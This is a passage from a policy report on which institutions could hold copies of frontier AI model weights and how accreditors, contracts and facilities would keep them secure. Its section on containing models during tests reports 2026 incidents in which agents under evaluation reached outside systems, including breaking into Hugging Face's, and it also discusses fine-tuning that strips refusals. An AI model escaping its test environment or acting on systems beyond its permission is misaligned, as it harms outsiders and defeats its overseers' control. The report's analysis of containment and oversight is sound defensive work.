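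A committee should approve each project before anyone runs it on the weights. The application would state the research question, the planned operations on the model, the people involved, the data that would leave and the end date. At least one committee member should come from outside the institution, and nobody should vote on their own project. The chair should be able to approve small changes alone, because researchers who have to wait a month for the next meeting will be tempted to use an old approval for new work.

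Money can compromise an institution even if its staff are honest. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small and risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. It proposes a pooled fund, which would weaken the link between a company's payment and the evaluator's findings.

A developer can create a conflict of interest without paying a recipient. Donations fund METR, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose, in the relevant report, any conflict it cannot mitigate. A recipient of weights would depend on the developer even more, because a developer that dislikes its findings could refuse it the next model. A recipient should therefore publish the gifts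 in kind it receives as well as its income. Staff who own shares in a developer, or are applying for a job there, should not work on projects about that developer's models.

Confidentiality agreements and close monitoring also make it easier for an institution to silence its staff. The agreements should exempt reports to the accreditor and regulators. The accreditor needs someone cleared to hear these reports. Otherwise, an employee may commit a breach by describing an unauthorised copy of the weights. The exemption should not cover posting the evidence online, which could expose the facility's defences.

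Liability can discourage smaller failures, such as an unrecorded copy or a late report, though it cannot undo a leak. Hurel and colleagues propose liability waivers or a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who act in good faith. This protection should cover provoking the model to misbehave inside the enclave and publishing a result that embarrasses the developer, but not skipping a required control. Outsiders have signed no waiver, so a recipient also needs insurance or a government guarantee to cover damage that its tests do to their systems.

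### AEF-1 and RUSI's controls

The terms between developer and recipient have to protect the research as well as the weights. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, sets what Charnock and colleagues call "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. It does not specify when an evaluator needs which kind of access. AEF-1 appears to be the standard that the AI Evaluator Forum promised for its San Diego launch (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum* event page).

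Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards to reduce what evaluators and developers have to negotiate. An accreditor could use AEF-1 to check that the contract for the weights permits the work described in the application. If the developer forbids the tests that justified the copy, transferring the weights adds risk without any benefit.

For protection of the model, Hurel and colleagues provide a table of controls for each risk. These are the main ones:

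| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves; no-export environments; watermarked outputs | Session logs; screening of staff; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | No logging of outputs to train another model |
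| Bypassing safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing; coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Access tiers by clearance or task | Vetting of the evaluator | Report of dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours; safe harbour |
| Accidental exposure | Secure handling environments | Training; a protocol for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents |
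| Stolen login details | Hardware keys; minimal permissions | Training; monitoring for anomalies | Security assessment before access; notice of breaches |
| Access that outlasts its permission | Automatic expiry of credentials | Termination checklists | End dates; a search for dormant accounts |

In their table of controls, Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control and for the procedures against rebuilding the model. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for everything else, and the evaluator is solely responsible for nothing. This makes sense if the model stays on the developer's servers, but a recipient that holds the weights has to operate nearly all the technical controls itself. An accreditor should therefore copy the table but reassign the responsibilities.

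Two of the contractual controls could also obstruct evaluation. A ban on logging outputs to train a rival model must still let evaluators keep the outputs they score. Hurel and colleagues also list non-compete clauses for intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues share the concern that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. But restricting an evaluator to one client would make it dependent on that client, so separate teams for each developer would be a better safeguard.

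Routine controls matter too. Hurel and colleagues recount a Business Insider report that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning the company's AI open to anyone. There is no evidence that anybody misused it, but a checklist at the end of the work might have caught the mistake.

### Permitted work and modified copies

Hurel and colleagues rate manipulation of the model as a high risk when evaluators can change its internals, but their table of controls has no row for it. The accreditor would have to write its own rules on manipulation.

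Staff should use the model only for approved projects, not for office work, commercial services or training other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests to help with a cyberattack. Someone outside the project should therefore read a sample of staff prompts.

A committee should distinguish between fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals and fine-tuning that teaches it something dangerous. Removing refusals shows what a thief could do cheaply with a stolen copy. Training the model on unpublished research about pathogens could make it more dangerous than any model the developer has. Before approving such training, the committee should ask why prompts alone would not answer the research question. It should also ask the accreditor whether the resulting copy would need a higher security level than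 the facility has, and if so, it should not let the project go ahead there.

Each modified copy needs a named custodian and an inventory entry that records the original version, the training data, the purpose and a deletion date. By default, the institution could delete the copy 30 days after the researchers have checked their results. It could keep the training data and settings so that the copy can be remade for later replication. The new copy may differ slightly because large computations do not always repeat exactly, but remaking copies when needed carries less risk than storing dozens of altered models.

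The small sets of extra numbers that some fine-tuning methods produce need the same protection as the full weights. A set of 100 million numbers at two bytes each makes a 200-megabyte file, which could leave the enclave in about 44 hours at 10 kilobits per second. A limit on outgoing data therefore does little to protect it. A thief would also need the original weights, but might steal those from the developer or another recipient. If the file contains what the model learned from secret or hazardous data, it could be more valuable than the original weights.

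The developer and the recipient must also agree on who owns a modified copy before anyone makes one. If a government laboratory trains a copy on classified records, the government should keep it, but the contract should require the government to tell the developer and the accreditor that the copy exists, how long it will exist and, in general terms, how dangerous it is.

### What may leave the facility

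Test results can be dangerous. If a model correctly answers 40 questions about making a pathogen more infectious, the transcript is a partial manual. Scores and summaries should leave the enclave by default, while transcripts with hazardous answers should stay inside. A trained reviewer who does not work on the project should approve each file before it leaves. Fixed formats make review easier because a table with 12 columns of scores has fewer places to hide data than a free-form document.

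Someone other than the developer should review outgoing files, since they can reveal the evaluator's test questions. An institution might cite the need to hide those questions as one reason for wanting its own copy of the weights, but that reason is becoming weaker. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw. Hardware attestation and agreed redactions of the code kept each side's material hidden from the other. AVERI still had to trust Google in part, and the pilot could not verify everything. Even so, an accreditor should ask an applicant why a similar arrangement would not be enough.

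Hurel and colleagues would require evaluators to report dual-use capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends, to the developer within a set number of hours. The recipient should inform the accreditor and the responsible government agency at the same time, because the developer may play the finding down, and other holders of the same model need to know if their copies are more dangerous than anyone thought.

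Publication of a flaw can wait longer. Cybersecurity researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. This works less well for model weights, because the developer cannot repair copies held elsewhere.

### Publication review and scientific independence

A recipient that publishes everything it finds could give criminals instructions, but if it publishes only what the developer approves, its work cannot reassure anybody. This conflict is hard to resolve because the people best able to judge whether a technical detail is dangerous often work for the developer whose model the paper criticises.

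A developer with a veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published study is accurate. Suppose ten studies test for a dangerous ability and three find it. If the developer blocks only two of those three, readers see one positive result in eight instead of three in ten.

Participants in a discussion among the government institutes that evaluate AI left open which information evaluators should share, according to a report by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. As UK AISI summarises it, Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, but "selective disclosure" of hazardous details. Evaluators would withhold data from chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests, and insights into jailbreaks. Withholding this information also keeps test questions out of the training data of later models, where they would spoil the test.

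The Canadian position is a good starting point because it separates the finding from the details needed to reproduce it. A recipient could always publish which version it tested, what kind of task the model could do, how many trials it ran and how certain it is. The prompts, training data and transcripts could stay in the facility. Other scientists could not then check the work, so a second accredited holder should receive the full details, repeat the test and publish whether it got the same result.

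The accreditor should also limit the reviewer's discretion. The contract could list the only grounds for removing a passage: danger to the public, the security of the copy, personal data, and trade secrets that the developer named in advance. The developer could comment but not decide. If it did not object within 30 days, the recipient could publish. The reviewer would visibly mark each redaction and state the ground for it, and a panel that the accreditor appoints would settle disputes. The recipient could always disclose that a dispute had taken place.

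Developers may refuse to hand over weights on these terms, and in most countries an accreditor could not force them. Some of their concerns are legitimate, since a paper on a model's internals could reveal its architecture to competitors. Advance notice of trade secrets addresses that concern, so it does not justify a veto over conclusions. The public accepts the risk of another copy of the weights because it expects to learn something from it, so an accreditor should refuse any project whose findings the developer could suppress. Classified government tests are an exception, because the government that needs the findings receives them even if they are never published.

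### Containing the model while it runs

Rules for staff are not enough if the model can also act. Many tests involve agents, models that can run commands, write programs and use other tools. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human personnel. It uses the definition of the US National Insider Threat Task Force, under which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Because the definition does not require malice, an institution can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model has intentions.

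An institution cannot vet a model the way it vets a person. A model has no employment history to check, and its good behaviour in one test may not carry over to the next. Evaluators may also have deliberately removed its refusals. The institution should therefore plan as if the model will use every permission it has.

Staff should give an agent only the tools its task needs, and never their own login details. An agent should not approve its own requests or review programs bound for the weight enclave. The logs should be on a machine that the agent cannot alter. Two people should approve any new connection between an agent and another system. Someone with no stake in the result should watch the test and be able to stop it.

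The main guidance documents contain little to help evaluators with this. Hurel and colleagues treat model misbehaviour as a separate category of risk but concentrate on human actors, and the SL5 draft has no specific measures yet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union back, does not cover agent tests or the configuration of isolated test environments. The network published it in July, the same month as two of the incidents below.

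### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, agents under test acted on outside systems in several incidents. The one at Britain's AI Security Institute in July involved 122 test runs. Evaluators repeat tests to get reliable statistics, but this also repeats any mistake in the set-up. They must therefore inspect the network traffic from the first few runs before starting the rest. The series should stop automatically if an agent contacts any address not on an approved list. Afterwards, the evaluator must examine every run, since a sample could miss some of the outsiders affected.

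Agents also acted on outside systems in tests run by the contractor Irregular. When a developer hires a contractor, the developer knows the model and the contractor knows the test environment, and each may assume that the other has checked that the environment is isolated. Hurel and colleagues classify most procedures as joint responsibilities, but joint responsibility does not prevent this mistake. The contract should name the person who confirms before each series of tests that the environment is isolated, and the person who informs outsiders if it was not. A recipient that brings in a contractor should remain answerable to the accreditor for the whole test.

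An evaluator has duties to people outside its contracts. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the July test during which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. An evaluator should promptly warn anyone affected and give them the technical details they need to find the damage. It also has to preserve the evidence. The outside investigators had only six days on site, so a recipient should agree in advance to give investigators the time they need and should keep its logs searchable.

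These evaluators were a government institute, a specialist contractor and a leading developer, so expertise is not enough evidence that an institution tests safely. An accreditor should instead ask for a rehearsal in which the applicant starts a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address. The attempt should fail in an air-gapped facility, and the inspector would time how long the staff take to notice it and stop the run.

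## Which kinds of institution could qualify

To hold a frontier model's weights, an institution needs a purpose that requires them, a secure site, vetted staff and sound rules. Institutions that are strong on one of these are often weak on another. For example, the university with the best research question may also have the most open building. An intelligence agency may have the safest site but also a reason to use the model against others.

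An accreditor can compare such different candidates by asking the same five questions about each. Does it need its own copy of the weights? Can it secure one? Can it vet everyone who could reach the weights? Is it independent of both the developer and people who would use the model for attacks? Whom does it serve? Institutions within a category differ, so the answers for the category are only a starting point.

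### Outside holders of frontier weights

Cloud companies already have frontier weights on their premises, because a provider that runs a developer's model in its data centres must have the weights on its machines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that the cost of training had led frontier AI companies into partnerships with the largest cloud providers. The provider's staff don't necessarily have the ability to read the weights. The developer might protect them with confidential computing, or it might rely on the provider's promises.

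A cloud company can host a developer's models while competing with that developer, as Microsoft does by selling access to OpenAI's models through its cloud and developing its own. An accreditor that caps the number of copies of the weights should count those in cloud data centres, because they may well outnumber the research copies it approves.

The best-documented transfer to a government institution took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, an announcement from January 2025, set out a plan to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, with Microsoft's help. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's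 *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado, which the laboratory had moved to a classified network.

The account of the briefcases comes from Vox, whose reporter visited in January 2026, eight months after the delivery. The laboratory's announcement confirms that the model runs there but does not mention a handover. Some kind of copy is almost certainly on site, because the laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet.

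The public record does not show whether Los Alamos received raw weights. OpenAI may have delivered an encrypted file that only Venado's processors can open, or kept its own staff in charge of the installation. Vox reports that AI is now being trained on data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests. The laboratory may therefore have fine-tuned o3, but Vox does not name the model trained on these data.

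Even less is known about the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Department of Commerce that tests frontier models. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements allow tests in classified settings.

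In a classified test, CAISI might run a copy of the model on a government network, or cleared staff might send questions to a secure site operated by the developer or a cloud company. The Decoder's account is consistent with either, so there is no public basis for saying that CAISI has held raw weights. Nor is there one for saying that UK AISI has, since a developer can grant early access to a model through an interface.

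### Government AI institutes

A government AI institute has its strongest claim to a copy of the weights when its test material is secret. For most other tests, an interface with high usage limits would be enough. Belfield expected that independent evaluation by such institutes would require structured access "and perhaps the weights themselves". That is about right, as long as the institute has to justify its need for the weights for each project.

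The institute can meet the security and vetting requirements because its government can lend it secure buildings, clearances and intelligence about threats. But an institute that recruits quickly from universities and AI companies may have few cleared staff, and a policy office is not a suitable place for a weight enclave. Government status does not guarantee careful testing either. In UK AISI's test runs of July 2026, agents acted on outside systems.

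Independence is harder to ensure. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements may hesitate to publish a finding that a developer dislikes. A legal right of access would help. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. But the RUSI commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. They would presumably be even more reluctant to give it a copy of the weights.

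These institutes also serve particular governments. RUSI points out that Britain changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name and that the United States refocused CAISI's mandate on national security. CAISI's parent department issued the June 2026 directive that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. Other countries could therefore learn from CAISI's published results but could not count on it to test for the risks that worry them or to tell them everything it found. A government AI institute's main difficulty is that its work depends on political decisions, sometimes those of another country.

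### The dispute over Britain's access

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. But the institute lost access to new American models in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes as the first time Anthropic had excluded it from pre-release evaluations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

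On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either US authorities had finished testing Astra first, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

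It is also unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Mythos 5.1 came out three weeks before the launches in Politico's report, so either the White House had made an earlier request or Anthropic had acted on its own.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute would again test leading models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest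 models.

None of these reports suggests that the institute lost access because of a security failing or regained it by fixing one. Technical fitness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a foreign recipient, because the developer's home government decides whether to allow any transfer.

Holding copies would have protected the institute only in part, because it could have kept studying the models it already had, but the dispute was about new ones. A government that values this leverage also has a reason to refuse foreign transfers from the start, since a copy is much harder to take back than a login. An accreditor should find out early whether that government would permit a transfer, because an applicant may otherwise spend years building a secure site for a model it is never allowed to receive.

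### Cybersecurity agencies

A national cybersecurity agency protects government systems and advises companies on their defences, and frontier models are useful for this work. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan said that two British government pilots had used such models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

Using a model to find software flaws rarely requires raw weights. An agency that scans secret source code has good reason to keep the code on its own network, but it could run a sealed copy of the model there, with weights its staff could not read. The agency needs raw weights mainly to measure how dangerous the model would become if a thief fine-tuned it for hacking.

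A national cybersecurity agency can usually protect a copy of the weights and vet its staff better than almost anyone else. Its main difficulty is its connection to offensive intelligence work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which also breaks into foreign systems. An organisation with both roles can report a newly found flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret and exploit it.

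The connection is awkward because a version of the model fine-tuned to test how well a criminal could hack with it would also help colleagues whose job is hacking. Deleting that version at the end of the project would not protect anyone if those colleagues had already used it. Foreign governments would have grounds to regard the agency's copy as a cyber weapon, and the developer's safety testing might turn out to have armed one side of a conflict.

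Some countries separate their cybersecurity agency more clearly from their intelligence services. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security is a civilian agency under the interior ministry, outside the foreign intelligence service. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is likewise separate from the National Security Agency. These agencies are better candidates, although governments can order agencies to cooperate. An accreditor should require a separate network and separate staff, and should read the access logs itself. If the agency refuses on grounds of secrecy, the accreditor cannot establish that offensive teams are kept out and should deny the agency a copy of the weights.

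### National laboratories

National laboratories that work on nuclear weapons have the strongest case on security. They already have guarded sites, classified networks and thousands of staff with security clearances. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. A copy held at a weapons laboratory could well be safer from theft than the company's own copy.

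Los Alamos is also acquiring the machines for this work. Its next classified supercomputer, Mission, will run "frontier-scale AI models" alongside weapons simulations, according to the laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026). Vox expected Mission to debut in the summer of 2026, but the laboratory says it will become operational in 2027.

The agreement with OpenAI covers about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. These scientists type questions to the model much as ordinary customers do, so an accreditor should instead ask how many administrators can reach the file that holds the weights. None of the public accounts gives that figure.

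The Los Alamos installation is weak evidence that laboratories need weights for evaluation, because the model is there for scientists to use on problems such as the ageing of plutonium. One director told Vox that AI tools might help produce a less reactive high explosive, which would be safer to handle. Weapons work of this kind may be legitimate for a nuclear state, but an accreditor of evaluators would want to keep such offensive use separate from testing. The accreditation would have to name the permitted projects and exclude weapons design, and a government could decline to apply on those terms.

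The laboratories' independence from the developer is also uncertain. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how fast people had become dependent on the new tool. A laboratory that relies on a developer for its daily work may be slow to publish test results that embarrass that developer. Engadget reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances review how the laboratories use the model. This is a useful check on misuse, but an evaluator could not let the company it evaluates review its projects.

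The laboratories have some experience with moving weights between sites. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore jointly trained a prototype language model by exchanging updated weights while each kept its own data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. A single memorandum of understanding covers their protocols for managing the data and transferring the weights. The laboratories built that model themselves, so they did not have to meet an outside developer's restrictions. The memorandum could still be a starting point for an agreement to share one developer's model among several laboratories.

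A national laboratory mainly serves the government that funds it, and much of its output is classified. It is the best candidate for secret tests of whether a model helps build nuclear weapons, but it would do less to reassure the public, who would never see the results.

### Universities

University researchers work mostly on methods, which they can develop on open-weight models. Their best argument for holding a copy of a frontier model's weights is that some of them will study questions that neither companies nor governments want to fund, and that they publish their results. Even for that work, access through an interface is usually enough.

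The main difficulty for universities is the openness that makes them productive. Their buildings admit students, visitors and delivery staff, and research groups run their own machines. Turnover is also high. A group of 12 with an average stay of three years replaces four people a year, each of whom leaves with some knowledge of the defences. Vetting a doctoral student to the level of a weights custodian could take up a good part of the student's time at the university.

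Research staff also come from many countries, which creates a legal complication in the United States. Universities can employ foreign researchers on much advanced work without export licences because the law exempts fundamental research intended for publication. A university that accepts a developer's restrictions on publication to obtain the weights can lose this exemption, and may find only after signing that many of its researchers need licences to take part.

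A university can avoid many of these problems by running a separate laboratory. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology manages Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre on an air force base, separately from its campus. An accreditor would assess that site and its staff, and would give no weight to the university's name. Such a laboratory would have the security of a national laboratory and similar ties to the military.

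Within a university, independence from developers varies by research group. A professor whose students hope to work for a developer, or whose computing power comes from one, has a conflict of interest. Universities serve a wider public than most candidate institutions because they publish and teach. That is a reason to let their researchers run experiments at a secure site elsewhere, but it does not justify keeping a copy of the weights on campus.

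### Independent evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations understand dangerous-capability tests as well as anyone. RUSI expects them to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. They can usually get that access by working inside the developer, without holding a copy of the weights, unless they have reason to distrust the developer's machines.

The main difficulty for nonprofit evaluators is money. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten people. An evaluator with 30 employees would have to hire one guard for every three existing staff, and would also have to pay for a shielded room and for people to test code. A grant could cover the building, but the guards must be paid every year, and a charity will look for savings in its security budget first when donations fall.

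An evaluator needs a government sponsor to get security clearances for its staff. According to RUSI, third-party evaluators have begun to lean towards national-security organisations to develop their methods alongside the government institutes. This gives them access to secret expertise, but an evaluator that depends on an intelligence agency for clearances may find it hard to refuse the agency a favour, such as an early look at a model's hacking capabilities.

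Evaluators are largely independent of offensive users, and their public reports serve people outside government, but they still depend on developers' goodwill. An accreditor should regard them as strong candidates to design and run tests, but weak candidates to guard the weights at SL4.

### International research organisations

An international body could be useful where countries do not trust one another's tests. If an American laboratory declares an American model safe, other governments may suspect that the laboratory has withheld something. Tests run jointly by scientists from several countries would be more convincing.

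CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would be a poor recipient, though it is the usual model for such an institution. It pools money from many states for machines that none could easily afford alone. Its founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to make its results available, so it could not run the secret tests that most clearly need a copy of the weights. Many of its scientists are visitors employed by universities around the world, and no single government could vet them all.

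Legal immunity is a further obstacle. Like other intergovernmental organisations, CERN has agreements with its host states that bar their police from entering its premises without its consent. This immunity protects scientists from political pressure, but it would also mean that an accreditor could inspect only by invitation, and that investigators might have to negotiate with the organisation before searching for a missing copy of the weights. The organisation could waive its immunity for these purposes, and an accreditor should insist on a written waiver before the weights are transferred, because after a leak some member states might have reasons to block it.

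Belfield considers the comparison with CERN seriously misleading for frontier AI. CERN and the International Space Station brought adversaries together because their science had few military uses, whereas frontier models have many. He also thinks the risk of espionage and theft is very high. He therefore rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, and instead explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies.

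Belfield's preferred comparison is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Its partner countries belong to tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. A testing consortium could work similarly, with a few states guarding the weights and the others submitting tests and receiving results. Belfield also mentions that the F-35 programme overspent and ran late.

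Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure, an allied project second and a private one last. He puts national projects first because a state can impose strict standards on people, buildings and networks. These are one author's judgements about projects that would train models, offered as a contribution to a debate, but the reasoning also applies to custodians, since every additional partner brings staff whom the others have not vetted. He rates the allied project higher on legitimacy, which is the main reason to want an international body.

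A proposal from 2025 would transfer weights to licensed entities in participating states. This avoids the problem of immunity, because each holder would be subject to its own country's police and courts. But it also creates more copies that could be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states each licensed one holder, and that the developer and every holder had a 2% yearly risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98<sup>21</sup>, or about 35%. States would also have an incentive to license generously, since each gains from its own holder while all share the damage from a leak. The proposal would need a common standard, outside inspection of the licensing and a low cap on the total number of holders.

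Ownership and custody can also be separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a plant in Kazakhstan stores and protects. An international body could likewise control who uses a model while a national site guards it. The comparison is limited because inspectors can find out whether uranium is missing by weighing it, whereas someone can copy a model file and leave the original in place.

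### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Needs its own copy? | Can secure one? | Can vet its staff? | Independent? | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Mainly for secret tests | Probably, with help from other parts of government | Yes, through government clearance | Depends on developers' cooperation and political decisions | Its government; the public when it publishes |
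| Cybersecurity agency | Seldom; a sealed copy often suffices | Yes | Yes | Largely of developers, often not of offensive users | Its government and the organisations it protects |
| National laboratory | For work with secret data | Best placed | Yes | May rely on the developer's tools; may also design weapons | The government that funds it |
| University | Rarely | Not on an open campus | With difficulty | Mostly of offensive users; ties to industry vary | Science, students and the public |
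| Independent evaluator | Rarely, unless it distrusts the developer's machines | Not alone at SL4 | Only with private checks, unless a government sponsors clearances | Of offensive users, mostly; relies on developers' goodwill | The public, funders and clients |
| International organisation | Where states distrust one another's tests | Unproven | With difficulty, across many nationalities | Of any single state, if no member dominates | Its member states |

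No candidate does well on all five questions. Institutions that can guard the weights tend to serve governments with military uses for them, while those that would publish the most useful findings tend to lack guards and clearances. National laboratories come closest for secret work. Work meant to inform the public is best divided between institutions.

### Facilities that several institutions share

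A shared facility would hold one copy of each model at a secure site and let approved outsiders run their tests there. The operator would guard the weights, maintain the machines and check what leaves the site, while the visitors would supply the questions and publish the findings. A university or small evaluator could then work on a frontier model without having to build that level of security itself.

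Venado is a national-scale example of a shared installation, serving scientists from Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. When Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network, several scientific projects lost access, according to Vox. The laboratory plans to remedy this with separate new machines for weapons research and less secret science. A shared facility for AI testing would need the same separation from the start to prevent the user with the most secret work from eventually taking over the machine.

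Sharing a site also makes security more affordable. Suppose that guards, a shielded room and code reviewers cost $20 million a year per site, and that each institution spends another $2 million a year on its own tests. Five institutions with separate sites would pay $110 million in total, or $22 million each. If they shared one site, they would pay $30 million, or $6 million each. If they shared two sites, so that one could check the other's work, they would pay $10 million each. These figures are invented, but sharing saves a lot whenever security costs far more than the tests.

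One large site is a more attractive target than five small ones because it would probably hold several developers' models, and a single intruder or dishonest administrator might reach them all. The operator should therefore keep each model in a separate enclave with its own custodians. It should also run each visitor's code in a fresh, isolated environment, so that one team cannot leave malware behind for the next.

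The site could be on the grounds of a national laboratory, which already has a guarded perimeter, but in a separate building with its own network. A board that includes evaluators, university researchers and a government AI institute should allocate time on the machines. The laboratory should have no say over what visitors publish and no right to use their modified copies of the models for weapons work. If the laboratory will not accept these limits, a purpose-built site would be better, though it would take longer to build.

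Foreign researchers are harder to accommodate. A site inside a weapons laboratory may be unable to admit them, and the host government could withdraw permission as suddenly as the White House did with Britain. Foreign researchers could instead submit tests for local staff to run, or an allied country could host the second site. Either option would need the agreement of the developer's home government. The operator should get that agreement in writing, with a notice period for withdrawal long enough to finish tests already under way.

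## Deciding who accredits and under what law

An accreditor needs the expertise to judge whether an institution can protect a frontier model, and the legal authority to act on that judgement. No body clearly has both. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can restrict a model overnight, but no US agency is responsible for accrediting institutions that hold weights. The European Commission can demand access to models, but only for its own evaluations.

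US officials have at least considered the idea. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, devotes half a sentence to it, listing "licensing requirements for firms granted access to weights" among several possible restrictions.

### Accreditation by the developer or the recipient

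A developer could accredit recipients by contract, without any new law. It knows the model best and can check that the recipient's machines run the agreed software. But it can inspect only what the contract allows, and it has no access to intelligence files on the recipient's staff. If the recipient breaks the rules, the developer can sue or withhold its next model, but it could also withhold that model because it disliked the recipient's findings.

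Developers already choose partners for early access to their models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes two such programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Their partners use a model without necessarily holding its weights. Even so, RUSI reports that security researchers have complained that it is unclear what kind of access developers have given them.

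The SL5 draft would let an organisation accredit itself through its own chief security officer. Under the US intelligence directive from which the draft takes its building rules, an intelligence agency official accredits the room. Self-accreditation makes some sense for a developer, which loses its own property if its security chief is wrong. The case is weaker for a recipient, whose chief would be protecting another company's property and might face pressure from colleagues who want the weights.

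The application could still begin with a formal declaration signed by the chief, who would be personally responsible for it. The chief could also sign off on small changes between inspections, such as replacing a failed server with an identical one. But an outside body would still have to decide whether the institution may hold the weights.

### Security agencies and civilian regulators

A national security agency knows which foreign intelligence services are active and what methods they use. It can check a custodian's name against secret files, and its staff know how to inspect a hardened building. It can also withdraw clearances and contracts from an institution that breaks the rules.

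The US National Security Agency (NSA) already has a related role. Under President Trump's executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they all belong to the same administration.

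Such an agency would probably also use the models, possibly for hacking. If it accredited institutions, it might approve its own copy and its partners' copies but reject an evaluator that intends to publish.

A civilian regulator would have less of this conflict and could explain its decisions in public. A statute could give it the power to demand documents, enter sites, order work to stop and impose fines. Its expertise would depend on its budget, and it would be less independent if politicians could easily replace its head.

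The obvious US candidate, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, is weak on both counts. Formerly called CAISI, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. An accreditor in that position would find it hard to refuse an applicant with allies in the White House.

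CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute might also apply to hold weights for their own tests. Neither should accredit institutions while it is a possible recipient, because it would have to judge both its own application and those of institutions competing with it for a limited number of copies.

### Assessors and the bodies that check them

A regulator could send independent assessors to inspect an applicant's site and base its decision on their report, rather than employ every specialist itself. It would need some assurance that the assessors are competent. Industry has a long-established way to provide this, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC 17011.

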